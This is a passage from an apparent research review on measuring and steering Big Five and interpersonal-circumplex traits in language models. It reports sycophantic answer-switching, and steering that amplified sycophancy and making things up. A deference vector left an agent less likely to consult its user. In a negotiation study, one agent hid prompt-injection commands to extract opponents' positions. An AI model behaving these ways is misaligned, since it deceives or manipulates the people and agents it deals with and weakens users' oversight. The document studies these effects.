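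Unreliable scores can't account for much of this gap. Cronbach's alpha for the four traits used averaged 0.61 to 0.72 in these runs, which would shrink a correlation by roughly a fifth. But the paper's conclusion that the Big Five "does not predict at all in this design" is a little too strong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between neuroticism and risk-taking runs from −0.10 to 0.15. If the other intervals are about as wide, a measured correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true one of almost 0.20, which would be as high as in people. There is firmer evidence that questions about a particular behaviour predicted it far better than questions about character did.

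### Separate conversations

If a model's questionnaire answers are still in the prompt during the task, it may act on them only because they are there. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, with the same settings. This is closer to real use, because a customer's conversation with an assistant will not contain the questionnaire that a developer used to test it.

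In the table, the first two columns of numbers give the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last two show whether self-report and behaviour each stayed the same when the researchers changed the format. The self-report is the model's attitude in the honesty task and its intention in the other tasks.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
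|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The models' descriptions of their own sycophancy stayed fairly consistent, but their behaviour varied. When a questionnaire about independent judgement came earlier in the same conversation, the models almost never gave way to the user, and 99.7 percent of the results were at the bottom of the scale. Without the questionnaire in the conversation, several of the same models switched to the user's answer 75 to 100 percent of the time. The questions evidently served as a hint about how to behave. A developer who asked an assistant about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation could be badly misled.

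Implicit bias showed the reverse pattern. The models sorted the words almost identically in both formats, so this behaviour was very stable, but it correlated negatively with what they had reported. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as a form of overcompensation known from research on people, in which those who try hardest to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

A simpler explanation is that the models describe themselves as fair but sort by stereotype regardless, and that trying harder doesn't make them more biased. The behaviour score in this analysis measures how well the sorting matched whichever policy the questionnaire had asked about, either unbiased sorting or fast, intuitive sorting. If a model always follows stereotypes, endorses the unbiased policy and rejects the intuitive one, its behaviour clashes with the policy it endorses and matches the one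 it rejects. This gives a strong negative correlation without any change in behaviour. Post-training could plausibly produce this mismatch between self-description and sorting by changing what a model says about bias more than the associations it learned from text.

A score describes a stable disposition only if the behaviour persists from one conversation to the next and the self-report correctly predicts its direction. Sycophancy didn't persist. Implicit bias did, but the self-reports predicted it in the wrong direction. Honesty came closest to meeting both conditions, although Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the two honesty policies were not true opposites. The models also differed greatly, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the best model in the earlier study,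 the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

When the models played 30 different personas, their self-reports became more consistent between conversations in most cases, but the nine models that had lacked a clear positive correlation between self-report and behaviour still lacked one. Questionnaires may still help someone choose between models, since the study found that differences in self-report between models went along with differences in behaviour, though this result is tentative because it rests on only 11 models.

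### What users perceive

Users mostly notice how a chatbot writes, which a card game or a yes-or-no answer can't show. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots, each with its own personality design, gave them personality questionnaires, and compared the scores with the impressions of people who had talked to the chatbots.

The chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with the personality that users perceived. This is more disappointing than a weak correlation between a trait and a single behaviour, because the self-reports and the users' ratings are supposed to measure the same thing. The self-reports were also only weakly related to the quality of the interaction, so a developer could not use them to find chatbots that people would enjoy talking to.

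The correlations are probably weak partly because one user's impression after one conversation is a noisy measure. If a single user's rating had a reliability of 0.4, for instance, even a perfect self-report could correlate with it at no more than about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. Zou and colleagues found in further analysis that the task also matters. A chatbot helping someone plan a trip has many chances to be pleasant but few to be anxious, so users may have had little evidence about its neuroticism.

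Having another model rate behaviour instead of users would be cheaper, but it may hide a weak link between trait scores and users' impressions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

### A trait or an instruction?

Some experiments have found large effects of personality on behaviour. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

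Each game lasted ten rounds, and each model played 100 games per condition against five fixed strategies. One strategy always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

The researchers first measured each model's Big Five scores. The models then played under three conditions: with no personality information, with their own scores in the prompt, and with one of those scores changed to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the strongest and most consistent effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, including the one that always cooperated.

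In this experiment the score was part of the prompt, so the result shows that a model acts on a stated score, not that a measured score predicts behaviour, a link that Han and colleagues mostly failed to find. The same data give little support for that link. The three models had almost identical agreeableness scores of 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27, yet they played differently when given no personality information. GPT-3.5 Turbo often cooperated with opponents that exploited it, and GPT-5 frequently defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate.

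Telling the models their own scores also changed how they played. GPT-4o cooperated more with the opponents that always defected or defected at random, and GPT-5 cooperated more with all five. If the scores had described a disposition that was already guiding the models, repeating them should have made little difference. It seems more natural to explain the change as the models following an instruction. This isn't decisive, because people can behave differently too when reminded how they see themselves.

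Sakai and colleagues argue that simple compliance with the prompt can't fully explain their results. A model that only associated high agreeableness with cooperation would cooperate with everyone, but their models adjusted to each opponent. That is a fair argument against the simplest kind of compliance. However, a capable model can follow an instruction to be agreeable and still adjust to an opponent that exploits it.

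At the low end, GPT-4o and GPT-5 treated all opponents alike, as crude compliance predicts. This lost them many points against tit-for-tat, where defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. The models didn't know their opponent's strategy in advance, but a selfish player would have had good reason to try cooperating. Their play resembles a caricature of a disagreeable person more than a selfish person's attempt to win.

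The evidence from people is also less consistent than the models' behaviour. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises two human studies. A 2011 study found that personality predicted choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when the stakes were real, and that low neuroticism and high openness went with cooperation. A 2014 study found that agreeableness predicted cooperation in a repeated game. The models' especially strong response to agreeableness could come from the meaning of the word. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma study, describes agreeableness as "cooperative, polite, kind, and friendly", and a model needs no general disposition to produce behaviour that the trait's description already includes.

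A better test uses a choice that the description doesn't settle. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *When artificial minds negotiate*, which used the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split €40, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The researchers gave 17 open models one of five profiles based on the Dark Factor, a measure of what selfish and exploitative traits have in common. The profiles ranged from someone who puts fairness before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests.

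When the models made the offer, they proposed an equal split 91 percent of the time with the mildest profile and 17 percent with the harshest. They accepted an offer of €8 out of €40 about 80 percent of the time whatever their profile. The profile did systematically change how they talked about fairness when they gave their reasons.

Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models complied in words without a matching change in motivation. But the profiles may have given responders less guidance. A ruthless character should take €8 over nothing, and a considerate one might also accept, because rejecting the offer would cost the other player €32. Comparing the responders with people doesn't show which explanation is right, because the paper says in one place that people with high Dark Factor scores accept more unfair offers and in another that they reject more. Under either explanation, the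 prompt changed behaviour most when it came closest to telling the model what to choose.

People can express their personality in more ways in an argument than in a choice between two options. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared three proprietary models with people in dispute resolution in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* and found significant differences in how they expressed personality in conflict. A persona that cooperates reliably in a ten-round game may therefore be a poor guide to how an agreeable person would handle a quarrel over a refund.

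## Can a model be set to a chosen trait profile?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, researchers wrote an agreeableness score into the prompt and the model played accordingly. A developer who wants a particular personality can do the same or describe the character in words. Two other methods alter the model rather than the prompt, either by training an added component that takes trait scores as input or by changing the network's internal activity while it writes.

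| Method | Input | What changes | Typical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trait adjectives with words such as "very" | Only the text that the model reads | Questionnaire scores and estimates from its writing |
| Training | Five trait scores | A small trained component | Judges guess the trait level from the text |
| Internal steering | A direction or set of neurons, and a strength | The network's activity during writing | Choices in everyday scenarios, or trait labels |

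### Nine levels in a prompt

To write their prompts, Serapio-García and colleagues adapted and expanded Goldberg's trait markers into a list of 104 paired adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative". They added qualifiers such as "extremely" to divide each pair into nine levels. For extraversion, level 1 includes "extremely silent", level 5 "neither silent nor talkative" and level 9 "extremely talkative", and the other adjectives follow the same pattern. Level 7 uses the adjectives for high extraversion without qualifiers: "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." Each prompt also includes one of the 50 short biographies from the researchers' earlier experiment.

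Twelve post-trained models each completed the 300-item IPIP-NEO under 2,250 prompts, one for each combination of five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies. In 11 models, the rank correlation between the requested level and the score averaged at least 0.80. Rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise with the requested level, but not how far they rise. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.80 for extraversion even though its median score rose only from 2.32 at the lowest level to 3.10 at the highest. GPT-4o's median rose from 1.02 to 4.90, almost the whole scale.

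The researchers then set all five traits at once, each to level 1 or level 9. The table gives the distance between the median scores at these two levels, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible distance is 4.

| Model | One trait at a time | All five at once |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |
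| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |

Control weakened in every model, and the researchers suggest that smaller models lack the capacity to follow so many instructions at once. The adjectives may also conflict. The full list uses "gloomy" to mark low extraversion and "happy" to mark low neuroticism, so a character low on both could be hard to play.

A questionnaire is a lenient test because its questions cover much the same qualities as the prompt. Four of the models therefore also wrote social media posts from the same descriptions, and a separate program that estimates personality from people's posts scored them. The average correlation between the requested and estimated trait levels ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across the four models. The weakest single correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

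The models' questionnaire scores correlated with the estimates from their posts at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. This doesn't mean that questionnaires predict better for models than for people, because the same adjectives were in the prompt for both tasks, and the prompts produced extreme characters, which tends to raise a correlation. The experiment does show that trait adjectives change both how a model writes and how it answers a questionnaire. The method isn't limited to the Big Five, and other designers use prompts that set warmth and dominance.

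### Trait scores as an input

PsychAdapter does without adjectives. Vu and colleagues feed the five scores into the network as numbers, using

h(l) = p × W(l)

where p is the list of five scores and W(l) is a table of learned weights for layer l. The result, h(l), takes the place of the layer's internal state for an extra word at the start of the text, so the scores can influence every word that follows. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this adds only 55,296.

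The training data were about 1.2 million blog posts and tweets. PsychAdapter learned to predict each next word from the earlier words and the Big Five scores attached to the post. The people who wrote the posts hadn't taken a personality test, so an older program estimated the scores from the topics in each text. PsychAdapter therefore learned what this program associates with extraversion, including its mistakes.

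Two psychologists read groups of five texts written at −3, 0 and +3 standard deviations and judged which level each group came from. They were right 87.3 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. With five levels and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, accuracy was between 68 and 77 percent for three base models, against 20 percent by chance. The control works, but the three-level test is easy because its outer levels are so extreme. Only about one person in 740 is three standard deviations above average on a trait.

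When PsychAdapter continues the phrase "I like to", its extraverted continuations are about partying and drinking with friends, and its introverted ones are about reading and playing computer games. More than 40 percent of the bloggers were between 13 and 17. Vu and colleagues suggest using such text to simulate clients for trainee counsellors, which seems sensible, but it gives little idea of how an extraverted assistant would do a task such as explaining a tax form.

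Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, aim at conversation and at continuous control, with a target from 0 to 100 for each trait. A small network converts the five targets into 64 artificial "words", lists of numbers that come before the real text. It learns from about 46,000 examples of dialogue and also from questionnaires. If p is the target divided by 100, the correct answer on a five-point scale is

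forward-keyed item: 1 + 4p, rounded

reverse-keyed item: 5 − 4p, rounded

A target of 80 for extraversion calls for a 4 on "I am the life of the party" and a 2 on "I don't talk a lot". In a second stage, the model writes five candidate replies, and another model scores each for naturalness and for distance from the target profile. Further training makes replies like the best candidate more likely and replies like the worst less likely.

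Cho and colleagues tested the result on two questionnaires kept out of training. When they moved one target from 0 to 100, the target correlated with the measured score at 0.97 to 0.99. Across 25 random profiles, the typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points, depending on the base model, whereas answering 50 every time would give an error of 28.9. These figures are excellent, but the method trains this skill directly, and the competing methods had no questionnaire training.

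Conversation is a fairer test. Two copies of a model with different random profiles talked to each other for ten turns, and human raters judged which copy showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. The raters also scored how natural the dialogue was.

| Method, on Llama 3 8B | Correct trait judgements | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores written in the prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 |
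| PsychAdapter | 71.2% | 53.6 |
| Internal steering | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

The human test covered only 50 dialogues, so the differences in trait judgements may well be noise. The differences in naturalness are much larger. No method could have reached 100 percent on the trait judgements, because about a fifth of random pairs have targets less than 10 points apart. FATE-5 is a good compromise, but a plain prompt does nearly as well on traits and somewhat better on naturalness, and it needs no training.

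The same experiments show that questionnaires can miss a change in behaviour. On Llama 3 8B, model judges identified the trait about 77 percent of the time in dialogues from both PsychAdapter and internal steering. Yet both methods had a questionnaire error of 28.8 points, no better than always answering 50. Han and colleagues had found the opposite problem, in which self-reports changed but behaviour hardly did.

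### Changing the network from inside

While a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called activations. Internal steering changes these numbers directly. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced a version called persona vectors in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model writes one set of responses under instructions to show the trait and another under instructions not to. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

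v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

During later writing, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations h:

h → h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The vector can also be used to monitor the trait, since activations that move along it suggest the trait is appearing. The original work studied traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *PERSONA* (2026) applies the method to the Big Five with ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, and adjusts their strengths as a conversation develops. It is also the basis of the steering method that produced the unnatural dialogue in Cho and colleagues' comparison.

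One weakness of such vectors is that the two sets of responses may differ in more than the trait. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, controlled for this by writing 500 pairs of reactions per trait, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. In one pair, a boss needs a project finished by the end of the day, and the narrator either organises the work or puts it off. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features active for one kind of reaction and not the other, and tested whether changing a feature changed what the model wrote.

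They tested the chosen features in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using TRAIT, Lee and colleagues' set of everyday scenarios. The table shows the percentage of answers typical of someone high on the trait.

| Trait | Feature weakened | No change | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 40 | 45 | 66 |
| Neuroticism | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| Agreeableness | 63 | 71 | 78 |
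| Conscientiousness | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Openness | 52 | 52 | 54 |

All five traits moved in the intended direction, but openness hardly moved. A persona prompt moved it between 40 and 62 percent. At least 94 percent of the answers remained usable. An ordinary difference of averages did worse. When the researchers used one to raise neuroticism, only 14 percent of the answers were usable, and in one example the model repeated the same sentence more than 20 times. Another, meant to raise extraversion, lowered it from 45 to 30 percent.

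### Reading a trait is easier than changing it

Researchers can often read a trait from a network's activations without being able to control it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait score. These directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait. Adding them to the activations changed which statements the model picked from a short list but had little effect on free writing. Other information in the prompt also easily overrode the steering.

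A regression finds whatever information predicts the score, but the network may not use that information when it writes. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a feature that was active in 88 percent of the conscientious reactions and 10 percent of the careless ones. Strengthening or weakening it barely changed the model's answer, which began with staying "calm and focused" at every setting. When psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features, they accepted only 138 as having a coherent effect on the trait.

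Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared how changing individual neurons in Llama 3 8B affects the model's activations and its answers. They showed the model the 60 items of the BFI-2 and identified neurons that were more active for one trait's items than for the rest. For each item, they then set the neurons for a different trait very high and those for the trait the item measures very low. A simple classifier that reads the activations switched to the intended trait more than 80 percent of the time for some traits. The model's own answer switched at most about half the time, and almost never when the researchers changed neurons in only one layer.

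The classifier read the same layer that the researchers had altered, so its high success rate is partly a product of the method. The model also only had to name the trait that an item measures. A model that mislabels "Is talkative" as agreeableness hasn't become more agreeable. The study therefore examines how a network stores trait concepts, and it can't show how a network would express those traits in its behaviour.

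### When one trait moves another

Someone who asks for a more extraverted model usually wants the other four traits to stay the same. Prompting with adjectives mostly achieves this. In one version of Flan-PaLM, median openness stayed near 3.00 while Serapio-García and colleagues changed the other traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most, though less than when the prompt targeted them. There was also some spillover in the posts, where one character whose only unusual trait was extremely low extraversion wrote about anxiety and depression medication.

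Internal steering can cause more serious mix-ups between traits. When Harada and Hamada pushed the model towards agreeableness or neuroticism, it often answered "extraversion" instead. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports an extreme case with traits of AI agents. Five vectors, aimed at traits such as persistence and deference, all mainly made the model act more independently and defer less, so they seem to capture one underlying tendency. The persistence vector had more than twice as much effect on autonomy as on persistence. The deference vector cut questions to the user from 78 to 16 percent of the model's tool calls.

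Some of this movement is acceptable. The Big Five are weakly correlated in people, so a realistic character who becomes more extraverted might also change a little in other ways. Zhang and colleagues argue that the side effects of their features resemble the human pattern. For instance, on a test of social abilities, the extraversion feature improved the model's self-expression but made it worse at managing details.

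The resemblance is looser than they suggest. The model scored 47 percent for social warmth with the neuroticism feature weakened and 56 percent with it strengthened. For the agreeableness feature, the scores were 49 and 51 percent. Some abilities were also tested with very few questions. The extraversion feature's gain in artistic skill, from 46 to 77 percent, is consistent with a change from 6 to 10 correct answers out of 13. Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate, so side effects aren't limited to personality.

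### Understanding a trait word

Successful control is good evidence that a model understands a trait word, meaning that it can apply the word to new cases. A model that produces nine ordered levels of extraversion, and carries them over from a questionnaire to posts about family and work, has learned a lot about what extraverts do. Zhang and colleagues' features also stayed active when the researchers reworded the reactions, so the features respond to more than vocabulary.

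Steering a model with a trait vector is weaker evidence that the trait organises how the default assistant behaves, because the method works for any quality the model can produce on request. A researcher could presumably find a vector for pirate speech by contrasting it with ordinary speech, and adding that vector would make the model talk like a pirate. This would not show that assistants differ in how pirate-like they are, or that a hidden level of this quality shapes their usual answers.

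*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) distinguishes traits that models already show from traits that steering can bring out. The study tested 53 traits in two open models and scored each from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with a persona vector at full strength. A trait is called natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on exaggeration, making things up and sycophancy, which the models showed much less by default.

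The traits that respond best to steering tend to be those that the default assistant lacks. This is partly because of the scale, since a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain only 5 points. The researchers only strengthened traits. Weakening a trait the assistant already shows would better test whether its ordinary behaviour depends on that trait.

Zhang and colleagues weakened their features without giving the model a persona, and anxious choices fell from 21 to 10 percent across a wide range of scenarios. This is the best evidence here that something like a Big Five trait influences default behaviour. But they pushed the activations in the opposite direction instead of only removing the feature's own activity, and a strong enough push can make a model calmer even if the feature was not active before. A stricter experiment would remove only that activity and test whether the assistant's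 behaviour changed across many situations.

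## How is a model's conversation placed on the interpersonal circumplex?

A questionnaire usually gives a model one score per trait. With the interpersonal circumplex, an observer can also describe a single reply, and so follow how a chatbot's manner changes from turn to turn. Psychologists developed the full scoring method for people, but it works on any behaviour an observer can rate. Most researchers who apply the circumplex to language models have used a quicker method instead.

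### Eight ratings and a cosine curve

The method starts with one rating for each octant. Suppose a user says they will resign tomorrow. The chatbot sympathises, tells them to read their contract first, and offers to go through it with them. An observer rates how well each octant's style describes this reply, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

If the reply has one clear style, the ratings should peak at that style and be lowest on the opposite side of the circle. A plot of the ratings against the angle then looks like a cosine curve:

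rating at angle θ = e + a × cos(θ − δ)

The elevation e is the average of the eight ratings. The angle δ is where the curve peaks, and it gives the style. The amplitude a is the height of the peak above the average, and it measures how distinct the style is.

To find the curve, the researcher first calculates a coordinate for each axis. Locke (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, which applied the circumplex to workplaces, gives these formulas, with each octant's letters standing for its score:

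warmth = 0.25 × [LM + 0.707 × (JK + NO) − DE − 0.707 × (BC + FG)]

dominance = 0.25 × [PA + 0.707 × (BC + NO) − HI − 0.707 × (JK + FG)]

The number 0.707 is the cosine of 45°, so an octant midway between the axes counts partly towards both. The amplitude and angle follow from the coordinates:

a = √(warmth² + dominance²)

δ = the angle whose tangent is dominance / warmth (plus 180° if warmth is negative)

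Locke applies the formulas to correlations between the octants and other measures, and *Distant and Distressed* uses the same kind of summary for the answers of a person or a group. The table gives this kind of summary for invented ratings of two replies, the supportive one above and a barbed one that praises the user's courage, then remarks that most people would have read their contract by now.

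| Octant | Angle | Supportive reply | Its fitted curve | Barbed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM, warm-agreeable | 0° | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| NO, gregarious-extraverted | 45° | 7 | 6.5 | 3 |
| PA, assured-dominant | 90° | 5 | 5.4 | 4 |
| BC, arrogant-calculating | 135° | 3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| DE, cold-hearted | 180° | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| FG, aloof-introverted | 225° | 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| HI, unassured-submissive | 270° | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
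| JK, unassuming-ingenuous | 315° | 4 | 4.2 | 3 |

For the supportive reply,

warmth = 0.25 × [6 + 0.707 × 11 − 2 − 0.707 × 4] = 2.24

dominance = 0.25 × [5 + 0.707 × 10 − 2 − 0.707 × 5] = 1.63

The amplitude is therefore 2.77 and the angle 36°, in the gregarious-extraverted octant. The elevation is 3.75.

The barbed reply has the same elevation, a warmth of 0.07 and a dominance of 0.68. Its angle is 84°, which is almost pure dominance, although its two highest ratings are for warmth and coldness. The formulas always return an angle, so the researcher also has to check how well the curve fits. With eight equally spaced octants, the share of the variation that the curve explains is

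R² = 4a² / (sum of the squared differences between each rating and e)

R² is 0.97 for the supportive reply and 0.16 for the barbed one. By convention, a value of at least 0.8 counts as a good fit, so the barbed reply's angle of 84° should be ignored. That reply mixes two opposite styles, which a single point on the circle can't describe.

If the observer rated every octant one point higher, the elevation would rise by 1, but warmth and dominance would stay the same because each formula subtracts octants from their opposites. A habit of giving high ratings therefore cancels out, much as it does on a questionnaire with balanced keys. Locke found that elevation had no substantive meaning on his questionnaire. Flattery of the chatbot does not cancel out, because an observer who raises the warm ratings and lowers the cold ones moves the reply towards warmth.

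Raw ratings also need a comparison group. Acton and Revelle report the average self-ratings of 716 students on Wiggins's adjectives, and the formulas convert these averages to an angle of about 24°. A chatbot at 36° on raw ratings may therefore have an ordinary style. To judge whether a reply is warm for a chatbot, a researcher would first have to compare each octant rating with its average over many chatbot replies.

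### When do ratings form a circle?

A good fit for one reply is weak evidence that the circumplex suits chatbots. Testing this requires rating many replies, or many models, and calculating the correlations between octants across them.

The circle's 288 predictions about these correlations come from comparing pairs of octants. Eight octants make 28 pairs, of which eight are neighbours, eight are 90° apart, eight are 135° apart and four are opposites. Every pair should correlate more highly than every pair that is farther apart, which gives

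3 × (8 × 8) + 3 × (8 × 4) = 288 predictions

The correspondence index is the number of predictions that hold minus the number that fail, divided by the total of 288. In the first sample for Locke's questionnaire about organisations, 283 predictions held, which gives an index of 0.97.

A stricter test requires the octants to be equally spaced and equally far from the centre. Locke's questionnaire passed this test in the first sample, but he calls the fit in the next only marginally acceptable. Acton and Revelle also rotate the axes and check whether the variables ever separate cleanly into two groups, one for each axis. If they do, the data have simple structure and the circle is the wrong model.

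None of these tests is possible if an observer gives only one score for warmth and one for dominance. Any two numbers define a point on a plane, so a researcher who has only these two scores must assume the circular structure.

Even eight ratings could mislead if one judge gives all of them. A judge model has learned from text that "warm" and "cold" are opposites, so its ratings might form a circle regardless of how the chatbots behaved. Human observers have similar expectations. One remedy would be to have different judges rate different octants, so that no single judge's assumptions about which styles go together could produce the correlations.

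### Dominant computers and labelled conversations

Researchers applied the dominance axis to computers long before they applied it to language models. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, gave computers dominant or submissive wording and tested them on 48 people. The journal article, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities* (1995), describes a balanced design that randomly assigned dominant and submissive people to one kind of computer or the other, so each combination had 12 people.

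Nass and colleagues tested the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which predicts that people prefer partners with personalities like their own. They concluded that a few cues are enough to create a computer personality, and that people respond to it as they would to a similar human personality. The hypothesis is compatible with complementarity, which predicts that dominance invites submission, because similarity-attraction is about whom people like rather than how they react. A dominant user could enjoy working with a forthright computer and still argue with it.

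Morrill, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Social Orientation*, used all eight octants, though on messages written by people. They had GPT-4 assign one octant to each of 30,021 comments from 4,188 discussions between Wikipedia editors. About half of the discussions ended in a personal attack, and the researchers tried to predict which ones from the earlier comments. A small language model given both the text and the labels was right 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best earlier method. This modest gain suggests that the labels contain some useful information.

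The labels describe single comments poorly. Three people labelled a sample of 423 comments, and any two of them chose the same octant for 47 to 59 percent of the comments they both labelled. GPT-4 agreed with a person only 20 to 30 percent of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from picking among the eight octants at random. People also used the assured-dominant label more often than GPT-4 did.

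Most disagreements were between neighbouring octants, such as cold-hearted and arrogant-calculating. Such a mistake moves a comment by 45°, which is less serious than coding a friendly comment as hostile, so an average over a long conversation might still be usable. The pattern is also consistent with a circular arrangement, but it is weak evidence for one because the definitions of neighbouring octants overlap by design.

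### Warm and dominant negotiators

The largest experiment with the two axes is a negotiation competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for AI agents, which held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their prompts. In one scenario they haggled over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the others they negotiated a lease or a job offer, where both sides can gain by conceding on the issues they care about least.

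GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, and again for dominance. One of the researchers checked the scores by rating some of the prompts independently. For most outcomes, the researchers then estimated

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

so each coefficient shows the effect of one axis with the other held constant. For whether the agents reached a deal, they used a logistic version of the same equation.

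| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No significant effect |
| Own points in the lease and job scenarios, all negotiations | More | No significant effect |
| Own points when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
| Joint value when there was a deal | No significant effect | Less |

Warm agents can earn fewer points per deal than cold agents but more overall, by closing more deals. For example, if failed negotiations earn nothing, a cold agent that closes 60 of 100 negotiations at an average of 55 points earns 3,300 points, while a warm agent that closes 80 at an average of 45 earns 3,600.

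Warm agents' lower average could come from the extra deals they close rather than from giving too much away. In the example, the warm agent might have closed the same 60 deals at 55 points, plus 20 with difficult opponents at 15 points each. Its average would still be 45, even though it conceded nothing extra in the 60 deals that both agents closed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare agents on negotiations that both would have concluded.

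The scores describe the prompts rather than the agents' behaviour. An agent told to be warm could still write curtly, and nobody rated the transcripts for warmth or dominance. Some indirect evidence suggests that the instructions took effect. Agents with warmer prompts expressed more gratitude (a correlation of 0.67), and those with more dominant prompts asked more direct questions (0.31). The researchers also didn't assign the prompts at random, so the people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, which could account for some of the extra deals.

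Some tactics have no obvious place on the circle. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Those opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

### Setting an agent to a position

In *Personality engineering with AI agents*, Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, who also worked on the competition, later proposed a way round the problem of self-selected prompts. Researchers would set each agent's warmth and dominance themselves, for example at 50 out of 100 on both, and then vary the two in small steps. Negotiation theorists often recommend being very warm and very dominant at once, but few people can keep this up. An agent could in principle have any combination of warmth and dominance and start every negotiation with it, without resentment from the last one.

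The proposal includes a test of complementarity that pairs agents in every combination of positions. Five levels on each axis give 25 positions and 625 ordered pairings, which would be far harder to run with human volunteers than with agents. Researchers could see whether contrasting or similar pairs reach better agreements. They could also switch an agent from warm to dominant halfway through, to test whether warmth helps most while the two sides are building trust.

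Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge several limits. An agent that behaves warmly may not have the stable disposition that warmth indicates in a person. Equal steps on the scale may change behaviour by different amounts, so going from 60 to 70 might have a larger effect than going from 70 to 80, and the size of the effect may depend on the situation. Results from one model may not hold for another.

They are more confident that agents will keep to their assigned positions whatever the other side does. This needs testing in every experiment, because earlier studies found that a model's behaviour can change a great deal depending on what is already in the conversation. If agents do keep to their positions, the test of complementarity can show which pairs do well together, but not whether one agent's dominance makes the other more submissive.

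### A patient that reacts

*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, from a group at the University of Münster, describes a simulated patient whose personality is meant to change. The patient has five levels of warmth and five of dominance, which gives 25 combinations. Each level has a short description that goes into the model's prompt. At the submissive end, for example, the model is instructed to leave decisions to the other person and to phrase any request cautiously.

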